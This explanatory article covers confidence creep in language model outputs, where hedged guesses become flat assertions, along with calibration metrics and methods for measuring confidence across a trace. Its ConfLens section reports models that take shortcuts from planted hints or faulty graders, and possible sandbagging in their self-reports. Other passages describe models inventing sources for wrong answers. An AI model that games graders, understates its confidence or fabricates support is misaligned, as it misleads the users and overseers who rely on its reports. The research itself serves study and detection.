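# Confidence creep in long language model outputs after an initial hedge

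## What it means for confidence to creep within an output

Confidence creep is a rise in a language model's confidence during a single output that no rise in accuracy matches. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it, so an early guess becomes part of the material from which the model produces the rest. The typical case begins with an initial hedge, an explicit statement of uncertainty at or near the start, and ends in flat assertion. Suppose someone asks when a town opened its footbridge and receives this invented answer:

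> I'm not certain, but the bridge may have opened in 1987. It opened two years after the 1985 flood, so the council probably paid for it out of the repair fund. Because the bridge dates from 1987, it predates the 1990 safety code, and the town has never had to test it against that code.

The first sentence hedges the date twice, with "I'm not certain" and "may". The second sentence drops the hedge by opening with "two years after the 1985 flood", which presents 1987 as fact, and its "probably" applies only to who paid. The third sentence uses the date as a premise for a conclusion about safety. The model consulted no record and worked nothing out between these sentences. A reader who remembers the first sentence can still apply its doubt to the last, but that doubt is lost if someone copies out only the last sentence.

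The same change can occur in a prose answer like this one, in a reasoning trace or in an agent run, but what could justify it differs between them. In a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the model writes out its work towards an answer and may discover something by calculation. In an agent run, the model acts, uses tools and reads the results, so it can get facts from outside. Going from "may be 1987" to "was 1987" is justified if the model has opened the council's minutes in between. Few studies follow a hedged opening through ordinary prose, so much of the evidence on answers like the footbridge one comes from related settings.

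### Expressed confidence, answer probability and accuracy

Expressed confidence is the certainty a text conveys to its reader, in numbers or in words. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to use both, from "I estimate a 30% chance of..." to "I am certain that...". Verbal expressions need numerical scores before they can be averaged. *MetaFaith* (2025) has a language model rate the assertiveness of a statement from 0 to 1, under instructions that rank "almost certain" above "very good chance" and "likely" above "probable", though not every reader would agree with the second ranking.

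Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to an answer, read from its output distribution. For the footbridge, a researcher could cut the text off at any point, prompt for the year and read how much probability falls on "1987". This probability need not follow the wording, and can climb while a trace reads as hesitant. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the phrases that raised the probability of the final answer included "maybe" and "option", which suggest the matter is still open.

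Accuracy is also a separate matter. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes experiments that swapped the answer a model had committed to. The internal components behind inflated stated confidence responded to the committed answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined hedges that models produce unprompted. It put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, each question once in full and once with a needed detail removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The answers were short and half the questions were deliberately incomplete, but the hedges did carry some information, which the reader loses when later sentences drop them.

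### Calibration and two measures of error

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the frequency of its being right. Among all the answers it gives with confidence $c$, a share $c$ should be correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

A system can be calibrated without being informative. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) point out in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* that a system that always reports 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions is perfectly calibrated but useless.

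The simplest measure of error is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy over a set of answers:

$$\text{gap} = \text{conf} - \text{acc}.$$

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found them 88% confident on average and right on 79% of questions, a gap of 9 points. The gap depends heavily on difficulty. One test asks a model to guess the age at which a person will die and to give the probability that the guess is correct to within a stated number of years. On the narrowest range, the models were 34.2% confident, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easy tests, they were underconfident. Comparing calibration at the beginning and end of an output therefore requires using the same questions at both points, or a change in difficulty will look like a change in calibration.

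Because the gap is a difference of averages, errors can cancel. A model that is 20 points too sure on half its answers and 20 points too unsure on the other half has a gap of zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_m$:

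$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|.$$

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and it can underestimate the true error, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes. It also varies with the number of bins and, according to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), can be misleadingly low when a model is nearly always right and uniformly confident.

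The two measures constrain each other. The overall gap is the weighted sum of the signed gaps in the bins, and by the triangle inequality the absolute value of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values:

$$|\text{gap}| = \left|\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)\right| \le \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr| = \text{ECE}.$$

ECE is at least as large as the absolute overconfidence gap on the same answers, and the two are equal when every bin is miscalibrated in the same direction. Wenger and colleagues prove the bound in another form. They take average confidence on wrong answers, weighted by the share of wrong answers, and subtract average doubt on right answers, weighted by the share of right answers. The difference equals the overconfidence gap.

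On the lifespan test of Michael and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap of −0.4 points and an ECE of 2.5 points, so small amounts of overconfidence and underconfidence nearly cancelled out. Claude Haiku 3's gap of 26.8 points and ECE of 26.7 points were equal up to rounding, because it was overconfident at almost every confidence level.

The inequality also works as a check on reported results. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions under four reasoning budgets, which limit how much reasoning text the model may produce. It reports a gap of 0.245 and an ECE of 0.015 at the largest budget, and a gap of 0.493 and an ECE of 0.044 with no reasoning. Neither pair is possible for the same answers. The paper's claim that calibration was worst after brief reasoning relies on the ECE figures, so it has little support. The gap halved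 between no reasoning and the largest budget, because accuracy rose from 46.1% to 73.9% while mean confidence rose only from about 95% to about 98%. Even that evidence is shaky, since only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable.

### When a rise is earned

Suppose a model starts out 60% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions, and 60 of those initial answers are right. Its confidence then rises as it keeps writing. The output could end in three ways.

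| Point in the output | Mean confidence | Right answers out of 100 | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60 | 0 | calibrated |
| End, every question solved | 100% | 100 | 0 | earned |
| End, some errors corrected | 80% | 80 | 0 | earned |
| End, no errors corrected | 90% | 60 | 30 points | creep |

Confidence rises most in the first of these endings, and the rise is fully justified, but a chart of confidence alone would make that ending look the worst of the three. In the last ending, a reader who bets at the odds implied by the model's confidence ends up losing money. At the initial 60%, the reader stakes 60 to win 40 on each question and breaks even. At 90%, the reader stakes 90 to win 10, and so wins 600 on the 60 right answers and loses 3,600 on the 40 wrong ones.

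All of this concerns sets of answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) observe in *Martingale Score* that it is hard to tell a justified update from a biased one using a single example. Even if the footbridge did open in 1987, the model may have had no grounds for saying so flatly. Conversely, a claim made with well-founded 90% confidence is wrong one time in ten.

Whether rising confidence is harmful also depends on where it starts. If a model goes from 60% to 80% confident while its accuracy stays at 80%, it has only corrected its earlier underconfidence. Creep is harmful when it makes confidence exceed accuracy, or exceed it by more. This can happen even if confidence doesn't rise. For example, a model that stays 60% confident while its accuracy falls from 60% to 40% becomes overconfident by 20 points. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which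 larger reasoning budgets sharply reduced accuracy while confidence stayed high. There is also some evidence that accuracy falls over the course of long factual answers.

### How a rational reasoner's confidence moves

Probability theory gives a standard for updates that does not need an answer key. For any fixed claim, a rational reasoner's expected later probability equals its present one:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{later}}(\text{claim})] = p_{\text{now}}(\text{claim}).$$

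A reasoner's current probability is already an average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is. Someone who knows today that tomorrow's evidence will make them more confident should already be more confident today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Under this rule, confidence can rise more often than it falls, as long as the falls are larger. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analyst deciding whether an event has a chance of exactly one half or some unknown chance. After five successes in a row, the analyst gives the second hypothesis a probability of 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 0.80, would raise that to 0.90, while a failure, with a probability of about 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. The analyst therefore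 becomes more confident about four times in five, but the average is still 0.84. Counting the outputs in which confidence rises can't establish that confidence creeps, because the size of the falls matters as much.

The rule also holds only for a claim fixed in advance. Confidence in whichever answer currently leads rises on average as evidence arrives, because the leading answer can change. Suppose each of the 100 questions has two possible answers, and the model assigns 60% to the leading one. Evidence then moves that answer to 90% on half the questions and to 30% on the rest, so its average is still 60%. On the second half, however, the other answer now leads at 70%, so the model's mean confidence in its current leading answer is 80%. That answer is correct on 80 questions, 45 from the first half and 35 from the second. A rational reasoner can therefore reach the 80-and-80 ending of the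 table. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) gives a general version of this point: the expected movement of a rational reasoner's beliefs equals the expected reduction in its uncertainty.

Grouping claims by whether they turned out to be true distorts the picture further. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove that if a claim is true, a rational reasoner's probability for it rises on average, even though the reasoner expects no net change. In the example above, if the researcher picks the claims at the start, the probability of original answers that are true rises from 60% to 75% on average, while that of false ones falls from 60% to 37.5%.

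If we instead track the answer a model ends up choosing, its probability can rise even when the model reasons rationally. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured the probability of a vision-language model's eventual answer at successive points in its reasoning trace, and found that it grew at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong. The rational reasoner with the 100 questions would produce the same pattern, because its final answer gains 30 points on every question, from 60% to 90% or from 40% to 70%, including the 20 it gets wrong. To tell whether the vision-language model's confidence crept, we would also need to measure its accuracy.

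The rule is harder to apply to a reasoning trace, in which the model observes nothing new and only thinks for longer, because classical probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) extends the rule to reasoners without that power. Its reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as a market sets prices, so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits against it. The paper shows that the reasoner's current probability for a statement approximately equals the probability it expects to assign later. Such a reasoner might start near 10% on the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, and calculation might move it to 0 or 100%, but it could not expect beforehand to finish higher. The result holds only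 in the limit, and nobody has shown that a language model reasons this way, so it is an ideal to compare real traces against.

He and colleagues turned the rule into a test for language models, the Martingale Score, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies it to an agent run in which new measurements arrive at every step. The test detects entrenchment, a predictable tendency to update towards the view one already favours, whatever the evidence. Entrenchment can be detected from the direction of the updates alone, but establishing creep also requires checking how many of the answers were right.

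## How confidence is measured at each point in an output

To test for confidence creep, researchers need a confidence trajectory, which is a series of confidence readings at successive points in one output. The readings can come from the output's wording, what the model reports when someone interrupts it, its answer probabilities, its internal activations, or another model's judgement of the text. These methods can disagree even about whether confidence is high or low.

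### Counting hedges and boosters

The cheapest method counts hedges, words that weaken a claim, and boosters, words that strengthen one. In 2026, van Nuenen and Sachdeva, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, applied it to the one-paragraph explanations that four models gave for their verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas. Their hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any form of "seem" or "appear". Their boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The score is the difference per 100 words:

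$$\text{net stance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}}.$$

A negation rule discards any marker with "not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or "n't" in the three words before it. The researchers deliberately kept the list of markers short. They dropped "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" after checking 200 uses and finding that none was a true hedge, since a phrase like "your reaction is reasonable" gives a verdict without expressing doubt.

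The study scores whole explanations, but the same count works sentence by sentence. Here it is for the footbridge answer:

| Sentence | Words | Markers counted | Net stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not certain, but the bridge may have opened..." | 11 | "may" | −9.1 |
| "It opened two years after the 1985 flood..." | 20 | "probably" | −5.0 |
| "Because the bridge dates from 1987..." | 24 | none | 0 |

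The score rises as it should, though partly by luck. "I'm not certain" contributes nothing because the list includes "certainly" and "uncertain" but not "certain", and van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their method only partly captures such phrases. The "probably" in the second sentence lowers that sentence's score, although it does not apply to the date. The third sentence is a flat assertion with no hedges or boosters, so it scores zero. A text that has stopped hedging therefore scores the same as one with a hedge and a booster that cancel out.

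The negation rule also causes errors. It deletes negated markers when it should reverse them, so the hedge "not definitely" is not counted. It also deletes the hedge "probably" from "it has no plaque but probably opened in 1987", because "no" comes three words before it.

Short passages also make the count very noisy. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded explanations of fewer than 20 words, and the first footbridge sentence is shorter than that. One marker in that sentence moves the score by 9 points. The largest average shift in their study, which came from retelling a dilemma in the third person, was 0.082 points, or about one marker in 1,200 words. To detect a drift of that size, a researcher would have to average the scores at each position over a great many outputs.

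The result also depends on how the start of an output is defined. The same study searched 9,831 reasoning traces for the first word or phrase that took a side. When "early" meant the first 15% of the whole trace, 8.9% of traces took a side early. When it meant the first third of the analysis, excluding any opening summary of the dilemma, 58.2% did. The definitions differ in both the size of the window and whether the summary counts, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more. Anyone who compares the start of an answer with its end must also define the start, and should do so before looking at the results.

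### What a marker is worth

Even a perfect count of confidence markers would not show how much confidence each one expresses. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define a marker's value as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers and got 20 of them right, so the phrase's value there is 64.5%. The researchers calculated these values for seven models on seven datasets, then used them to predict accuracy on new questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on other datasets. The ranking of markers by value was also only weakly consistent across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21.

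The problem could be worse in long answers than in these short ones, because a long answer can change subject. Suppose claims marked "probably" are right 80% of the time when a model writes about local history and 60% of the time when it writes about safety law. An answer that moves from local history to safety law could use "probably" at the same rate throughout, even though the claims it marks become less reliable.

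Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared uncertainty markers with how consistently a model repeats a claim when it answers the same question again. For most of their 13 models, the markers fell in a similar order across datasets, as long as "no hedge" counted as a marker. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. For most of the models they report on, then, the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences is more stable than the differences among hedges. Recording whether each mention of a claim is hedged is therefore safer than placing "perhaps" and "probably" on a numerical scale. A language model judge can do this for each claim, since it can identify which claim a hedge applies to, and it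 can also pick the more certain of two versions of a claim.

### Interrupting the model to ask

A researcher can also ask the model how confident it is at successive points in the output. At each point, the researcher copies the text so far, adds a question such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the bridge opened in 1987?", records the reply and discards the copy. Otherwise, the question would become part of the text from which the model writes its next sentence.

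Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used two versions of this method after each step of a reasoning trace. In the verbal version, the model gives a number for its confidence that the answer it derives from the text so far would pass an automatic check. In the other, called P(pass), the model chooses between "pass" and "not pass", and the reading comes from the probabilities of the two words:

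$$\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{pass}) + P(\text{not pass})}.$$

The reader of the original output never sees the reply to such a question, and a model may express doubt in the reply that the output doesn't convey. A question that refers only to "your answer" can also mislead. If a model is 60% sure of 1987 at one cut and 80% sure of 1991 at the next, it will seem to have gained confidence, although it has abandoned its first claim.

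### Forcing an answer

Forced answering does without self-report and reads the answer probability at each cut, once the researcher has added text that ends the reasoning and opens the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* compares this with the probability of the same answer when the model does no reasoning. For a question $x$, a reasoning trace $r$ and the answer $\hat{y}$ that the model eventually gives, the shift is

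$$\Delta s = s(\hat{y} \mid x, r) - s(\hat{y} \mid x),$$

where $s$ is a score calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Replacing $r$ with the trace up to some point $t$ gives a shift for every cut. If the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 30% with no reasoning, 45% after the first step and 95% after the last, the shift grows from 15 to 65 points.

The simplest score multiplies the token probabilities together, which makes long answers look doubtful next to short ones. Five tokens at 90% each come to 59%, and ten come to 35%. Other scores correct for length, but none of them can say whether a high probability reflects good grounds. *The Cost of Reasoning* therefore checks whether the average shift is the same for right and wrong answers:

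$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \hat{y} \text{ right}] \approx \mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \hat{y} \text{ wrong}].$$

If it is, the extra probability doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of it may arise because the answer already appears in the trace and the model can repeat it. The paper tests this possibility by masking the answer.

Forced answering is also limited at early cuts, because the answer a model gives when made to stop there may differ from the one its reasoning was leading to.

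### ConfLens and DACS

Zhang and colleagues built ConfLens, a framework that works with any of these confidence measures. It measures confidence after each reasoning step, plots the values against progress through the trace, and summarises the curve by the area under it. It is designed to detect shortcut reasoning, in which a model gets its answer from a hint or a flaw in the grading and then writes a plausible derivation. A model that has its answer from the start should be confident early, so the area should be large.

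The researchers created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they wrote in the prompt that a Stanford professor thought the answer was X, where X was the correct answer. In the second, they trained models on questions with the answer planted in the prompt, for example as the question's index number. In the third, they trained models with a faulty grader, which in mathematics also accepted any multiple of 5. They counted a trace as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or fault and failed without it.

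They then compared five ways of reading confidence. Sequence likelihood is the probability of the correct answer at each cut, so it requires an answer key. Self-consistency samples eight answers at each cut and takes the share of the most common one. P(pass) and verbal confidence work as described above. The fifth, the Distributional Answer Commitment Score (DACS), was their own proposal. It forces an answer and measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are over the first token of that answer, using negative entropy:

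$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens scores −0.69, a 90–10 split scores −0.33, and certainty scores 0.

The table gives the AUROC for telling shortcut traces from honest ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score below 0.5 means the shortcut traces tended to have lower confidence.

| Reading | Maths, stated hint | Maths, planted answer | Maths, faulty grader | Code, stated hint | Code, planted answer | Code, faulty grader |
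|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 | 0.630 | 0.749 | 0.307 |
| Self-consistency | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 | 0.623 | 0.716 | 0.743 |
| P(pass) | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 | 0.135 | 0.261 | 0.572 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.588 | 0.540 |
| DACS | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.773 |

(The paper gives the DACS result for maths with a faulty grader as 0.904 in one place and 0.928 in another.)

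With a faulty grader in mathematics, self-consistency and sequence likelihood gave nearly opposite results, 0.941 and 0.100. The model was confidently working toward a multiple of 5, while sequence likelihood measured the likelihood of the correct answer, which the model was not going to give. On code with a stated hint, confidence was somewhat higher in shortcut traces than in honest ones when measured by DACS, but much lower when measured by P(pass). Zhang and colleagues interpret the low self-reports as sandbagging, meaning that the models understated their confidence when they took shortcuts. The models may instead have rated a weak derivation as weak, and the detection figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

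The table shows how far the readings disagree, but not which one is best for studying creep, because ConfLens gives higher scores for a larger area under the confidence curve, not for a rise. A trace with readings of 90%, 90% and 90% has a larger area than one with readings of 30%, 60% and 90%, but only the second rises, by 60 points. To study creep, one would keep the curve, measure its change from start to end, and compare that with the change in accuracy.

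DACS has two further limitations. It doesn't track which answer is most likely, so the score stays the same if the model switches from 1987 to 1991 with equal confidence. It also measures only the first token, so the score depends on how the model splits answers into tokens. If a model writes 1987 as "198" followed by "7", then 1985, 1986 and 1987 all begin with the same token, and the score can indicate near-certainty before the year is settled.

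Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, estimate doubt at each token without cutting the trace. They take lists of words for doubt and certainty, find the corresponding directions in a model's internal activations, and subtract one from the other to get axes for four kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and conflicting evidence. Projecting each token's activations onto these axes gives the estimates. Pushing the activations along the axes made models hesitate even over simple questions, which is evidence that the axes capture something the models use. But the paper only tests the accuracy of a single score for the whole trace, so those tests don't establish that the estimates are right at each token.

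Braun and colleagues also warn that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that many uncertainty scores partly measure length. This can distort results when averaging confidence across outputs at each token position. Only the long outputs reach token 2,000, and if those answer the harder questions, the average will change there even if confidence stays constant within each output. Comparing the same set of outputs at the start and at the end avoids this.

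### The Martingale Score

The Martingale Score of He and colleagues relies on a reader. A judge model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives a question with two possible outcomes and a list of reasoning steps. It fills in a probability for one of the outcomes before the first step and after each later one. In the simplest version, the opening reading serves as the prior and the final reading as the posterior. The score comes from a regression of the update on the prior, over many questions:

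$$b_{\text{posterior}} - b_{\text{prior}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon.$$

The score is the estimated slope $\beta_1$. Under the martingale rule, it should be zero for a rational reasoner.

Take two questions. On one, the judge's reading goes from 0.6 to 0.66, and on the other from 0.4 to 0.34. The updates are +0.06 and −0.06, and the priors lie 0.1 above and 0.1 below their mean of 0.5. The slope is

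$$\frac{(0.06)(0.1) + (-0.06)(-0.1)}{(0.1)^2 + (-0.1)^2} = \frac{0.012}{0.02} = 0.6.$$

Each reading has moved 60% further from the middle, in the direction it already leaned. This is entrenchment.

The main scores in He and colleagues' paper are slopes per reasoning step, which look much smaller than slopes from start to finish. If every step increased a reading's distance from 0.5 by 5%, the slope per step would be 0.05. Over ten steps, the distance would grow by a factor of $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$, so the slope from start to finish would be 0.63.

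The slope does not detect a rise in confidence that is the same at every starting level. If the two readings went from 0.6 to 0.7 and from 0.4 to 0.5, the slope would be zero, even though a reasoner whose confidence rises ten points every time is breaking the martingale rule. The average update is therefore as important as the slope for measuring creep.

The prompt instructs the judge to give its own probability as an independent observer, so the readings reflect how convincing the text is to that particular judge. A judge with prior information that the bridge opened in 1991 could give 1987 a low probability throughout, even if the text stated that date without hedging.

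Judges also make errors, and errors in the prior bias the slope because the prior appears on both sides of the regression. When the judge happens to read an opening too high, the prior goes up and the measured update goes down by the same amount. If the errors are unrelated to the true readings, the measured slope tends towards

$$\frac{\beta V_b - V_u + C_{uv}}{V_b + V_u},$$

where $\beta$ is the true slope, $V_b$ the variance of the true priors, $V_u$ the variance of the judge's errors on the openings, and $C_{uv}$ the covariance between its errors on openings and endings. Suppose true priors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the judge's errors one of 0.1, so that $V_b = 0.04$ and $V_u = 0.01$.

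| Judge's error on the ending | Measured slope if the true slope is 0 | Measured slope if the true slope is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| independent of the error on the opening | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| same as on the opening | 0 | 0.48 |
| twice the error on the opening | +0.20 | 0.68 |

Independent noise pulls the slope towards −1, so it can hide entrenchment but can't produce a positive score by itself. The last row is the worrying case because the judge is itself a language model and writes all its probabilities in one pass, one after another. If it misreads an opening and then builds on the mistake, its own entrenchment will look like entrenchment in the model under test.

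He and colleagues compared the readings of their judge, GPT-4o, with those of two human raters and three other language models. The human raters' readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, on fewer than 200 readings each, and the other models' readings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78. These correlations suggest that the noise is moderate, but they are less informative about drift, which several language models might share. Giving the opening and the ending to separate judges, neither of which sees the other's number, would keep one reading from influencing the next.

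### The selection trap

As the example of the 100 questions showed, the probability of a model's final answer can rise even when the model reasons rationally. The model gives the answer that is most probable at the end, so the trajectory leaves out answers whose probability rose early and then collapsed.

Two hypothetical models answer multiple-choice questions, starting with 25% confidence in each of four options. One works out every answer correctly and ends up certain. The other picks an option at random halfway through and becomes certain of it. Confidence in the final answer rises from 25% to 100% in both cases, so the two trajectories can look identical. But the second model is right only a quarter of the time, so it ends with an overconfidence gap of 75 points.

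The trap affects $\Delta s$ directly, because $\hat{y}$ is the answer selected with reasoning, and the baseline is the probability of that same answer without reasoning. Self-consistency and DACS don't track a fixed answer, but they have a related problem because both measure how far the model has settled on something, which any successful reasoning will increase.

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing the claim to measure before the output continues. A hedged opening such as "the bridge may have opened in 1987" already names the claim. They can then generate many continuations from that opening and average the final probability of 1987 over all of them, including those that switch to another date or drop the matter. If the probability was 40% at the opening and averages 60% at the end, the model is biased towards its own first guess. Searching finished answers for ones that begin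 with "may" and end with "was" would reintroduce selection bias, because it keeps only the cases in which the hedge disappeared.

Even this average would not reveal the overconfidence of the model that picks at random. Over many continuations, the model settles on each option a quarter of the time, so each option's average stays at 25%. Detecting the overconfidence requires checking the model's answers.

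### What a clean test would need

A clean test of confidence creep after an initial hedge would use pairs of openings that make the same claim and differ only in whether it is hedged. The set would include both true and false claims. An experimenter who writes the openings can match them exactly, but a model may respond differently to inserted words than to its own, so some of the hedges should be ones the model produced unprompted.

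The experimenter would then let the model continue and measure confidence in the same claim at fixed points, using copies that are discarded afterward. They would need at least two methods, one for the wording and one for the answer probability, because the two can diverge. The experimenter would also have to check whether what the text asserts at each point is true, because the model may correct the date halfway through, and a rise in confidence after a correction may be justified.

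Finally, the test needs a control without continuation. In the control, the model's opening is followed by an equally long passage on an unrelated subject, and the experimenter takes the same readings. This separates the effect of developing the claim from the effects of length and of asking again. The result is a difference between two changes in the overconfidence gap:

$$(\text{gap}_{\text{end}} - \text{gap}_{\text{start}})_{\text{continued}} - (\text{gap}_{\text{end}} - \text{gap}_{\text{start}})_{\text{control}}.$$

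Suppose mean confidence in the hedged claims rises from 55% to 80% when the model continues its answer, while accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. The gap between confidence and accuracy then widens by 20 points, from 5 to 25. In the control, confidence rises from 55% to 60% and accuracy stays at 50%, so the gap widens by only 5 points. Continuing the answer therefore accounts for 15 of the 20 points of widening. Running the flat openings through the same procedure would show whether the hedge made any difference.

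None of the studies in this section runs this test on ordinary prose. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva score the stance of whole explanations of moral verdicts, which have no answer key. The two studies of markers compare words with accuracy or consistency but do not track a claim through an answer. Zhang and colleagues and *The Cost of Reasoning* measure confidence repeatedly on questions with known answers, but they do so in reasoning traces and without matched hedged openings. He and colleagues measure belief after every step and know the outcomes of their forecasting questions, but they have no control in which the reasoning stops.

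## The view that continued reasoning strengthens an early guess without new evidence

On this view, a model treats its own text as evidence. It makes a hedged guess, then writes the next sentences with that guess in its context. The growing text makes the guess look well supported. The model's confidence rises, but its accuracy stays the same because it has received no new information.

### From "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure"

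The clearest example comes from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025), which tested 14 reasoning models released in 2025 on questions they had to answer without a search tool. One question was in which year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The prompt instructed the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, leaned towards 2012, and declined to answer.

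At high effort, the same model considered 2008 and 2004 before writing "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned a half-remembered sentence giving 2005 as the year, a CV that might list the fellowship under 2005, and an entry for 2005 on the AAAI website. The model had no access to any of these, and the correct year is 1993. It expressed doubt several times ("But I'm not entirely sure"), each time following it with another recollection of the same kind. Near the end it wrote that it was "fairly sure it's 2005", and it answered 2005.

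Before 2005 first appears in the trace, the model also produces the false claim that AAAI began naming fellows in 2001, which rules out the correct answer. This is snowballing, in which an early false claim leads to further false claims that support it.

The example doesn't fit the simplest version of the view, in which the model settles on its first guess. The first guess was 2008, and the model had mentioned it three times before it wrote "maybe in 2005". The model became more confident in a later guess, once it had begun to invent sources for it.

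Another trace from the study is arguably stronger evidence, because the model reached the premises of the right answer and dismissed them. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to name the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. It assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024, picked a game from 2014 and decided that its villain was "The Ark". Late in the trace, it considered the correct dates, 2022 for *Wonderlands* and 2012 for the earlier game, *Borderlands 2*, which lead to the right answer, Handsome Jack. It rejected them, writing "But 2022 is not 10 years prior", and went back to the Ark.

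### What longer reasoning did to 14 models

Zhao and colleagues tested models on 800 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and about 1,400 from two other sets. Reasoning for longer did not consistently improve accuracy for most models, and for several it increased the share of questions answered wrongly. On SimpleQA, that share rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5 as their reasoning traces grew more than eightfold.

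Of gpt-oss-20b's new SimpleQA errors at higher effort, 95.0% were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. The extra reasoning therefore added errors mainly by replacing "I don't know", the strongest hedge, with a wrong answer, rather than by changing right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so the newly attempted questions can have added few right answers on balance.

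By contrast, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they declined to answer more often. Among the SimpleQA errors that extra reasoning removed, 93.1% of Grok-3 mini's and 88.8% of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's became "I don't know". So although gpt-oss-20b becomes surer as it continues, writing more text does not necessarily have that effect.

Wrong answers can also increase because a larger token budget lets a model finish reasoning and answer instead of declining. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out of room and declined, but with 512 it could finish. One question was about the bond on which a Florida jail released Jeffrey Epstein in July 2006. In the 512-token run, the summary of the model's reasoning describes a "mental simulation" of a search in which CNN and *The New York Times* agree on $2 million, but the correct figure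 is $3,000. The invented sources fit the view well, but some of Gemini's additional errors may have occurred only because it had enough tokens to reach an answer.

Some reasoning does help on factual questions. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with almost no reasoning to 41.4% at low effort, while its error rate fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. The flat accuracy and growing error counts appear when models reason beyond that point.

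### Does the wrong answer really come earlier?

The study also reports that gpt-oss-20b reaches its wrong answers proportionally earlier in the trace when it reasons for longer. On SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts, the figure fell from 68.2% to 26.3%.

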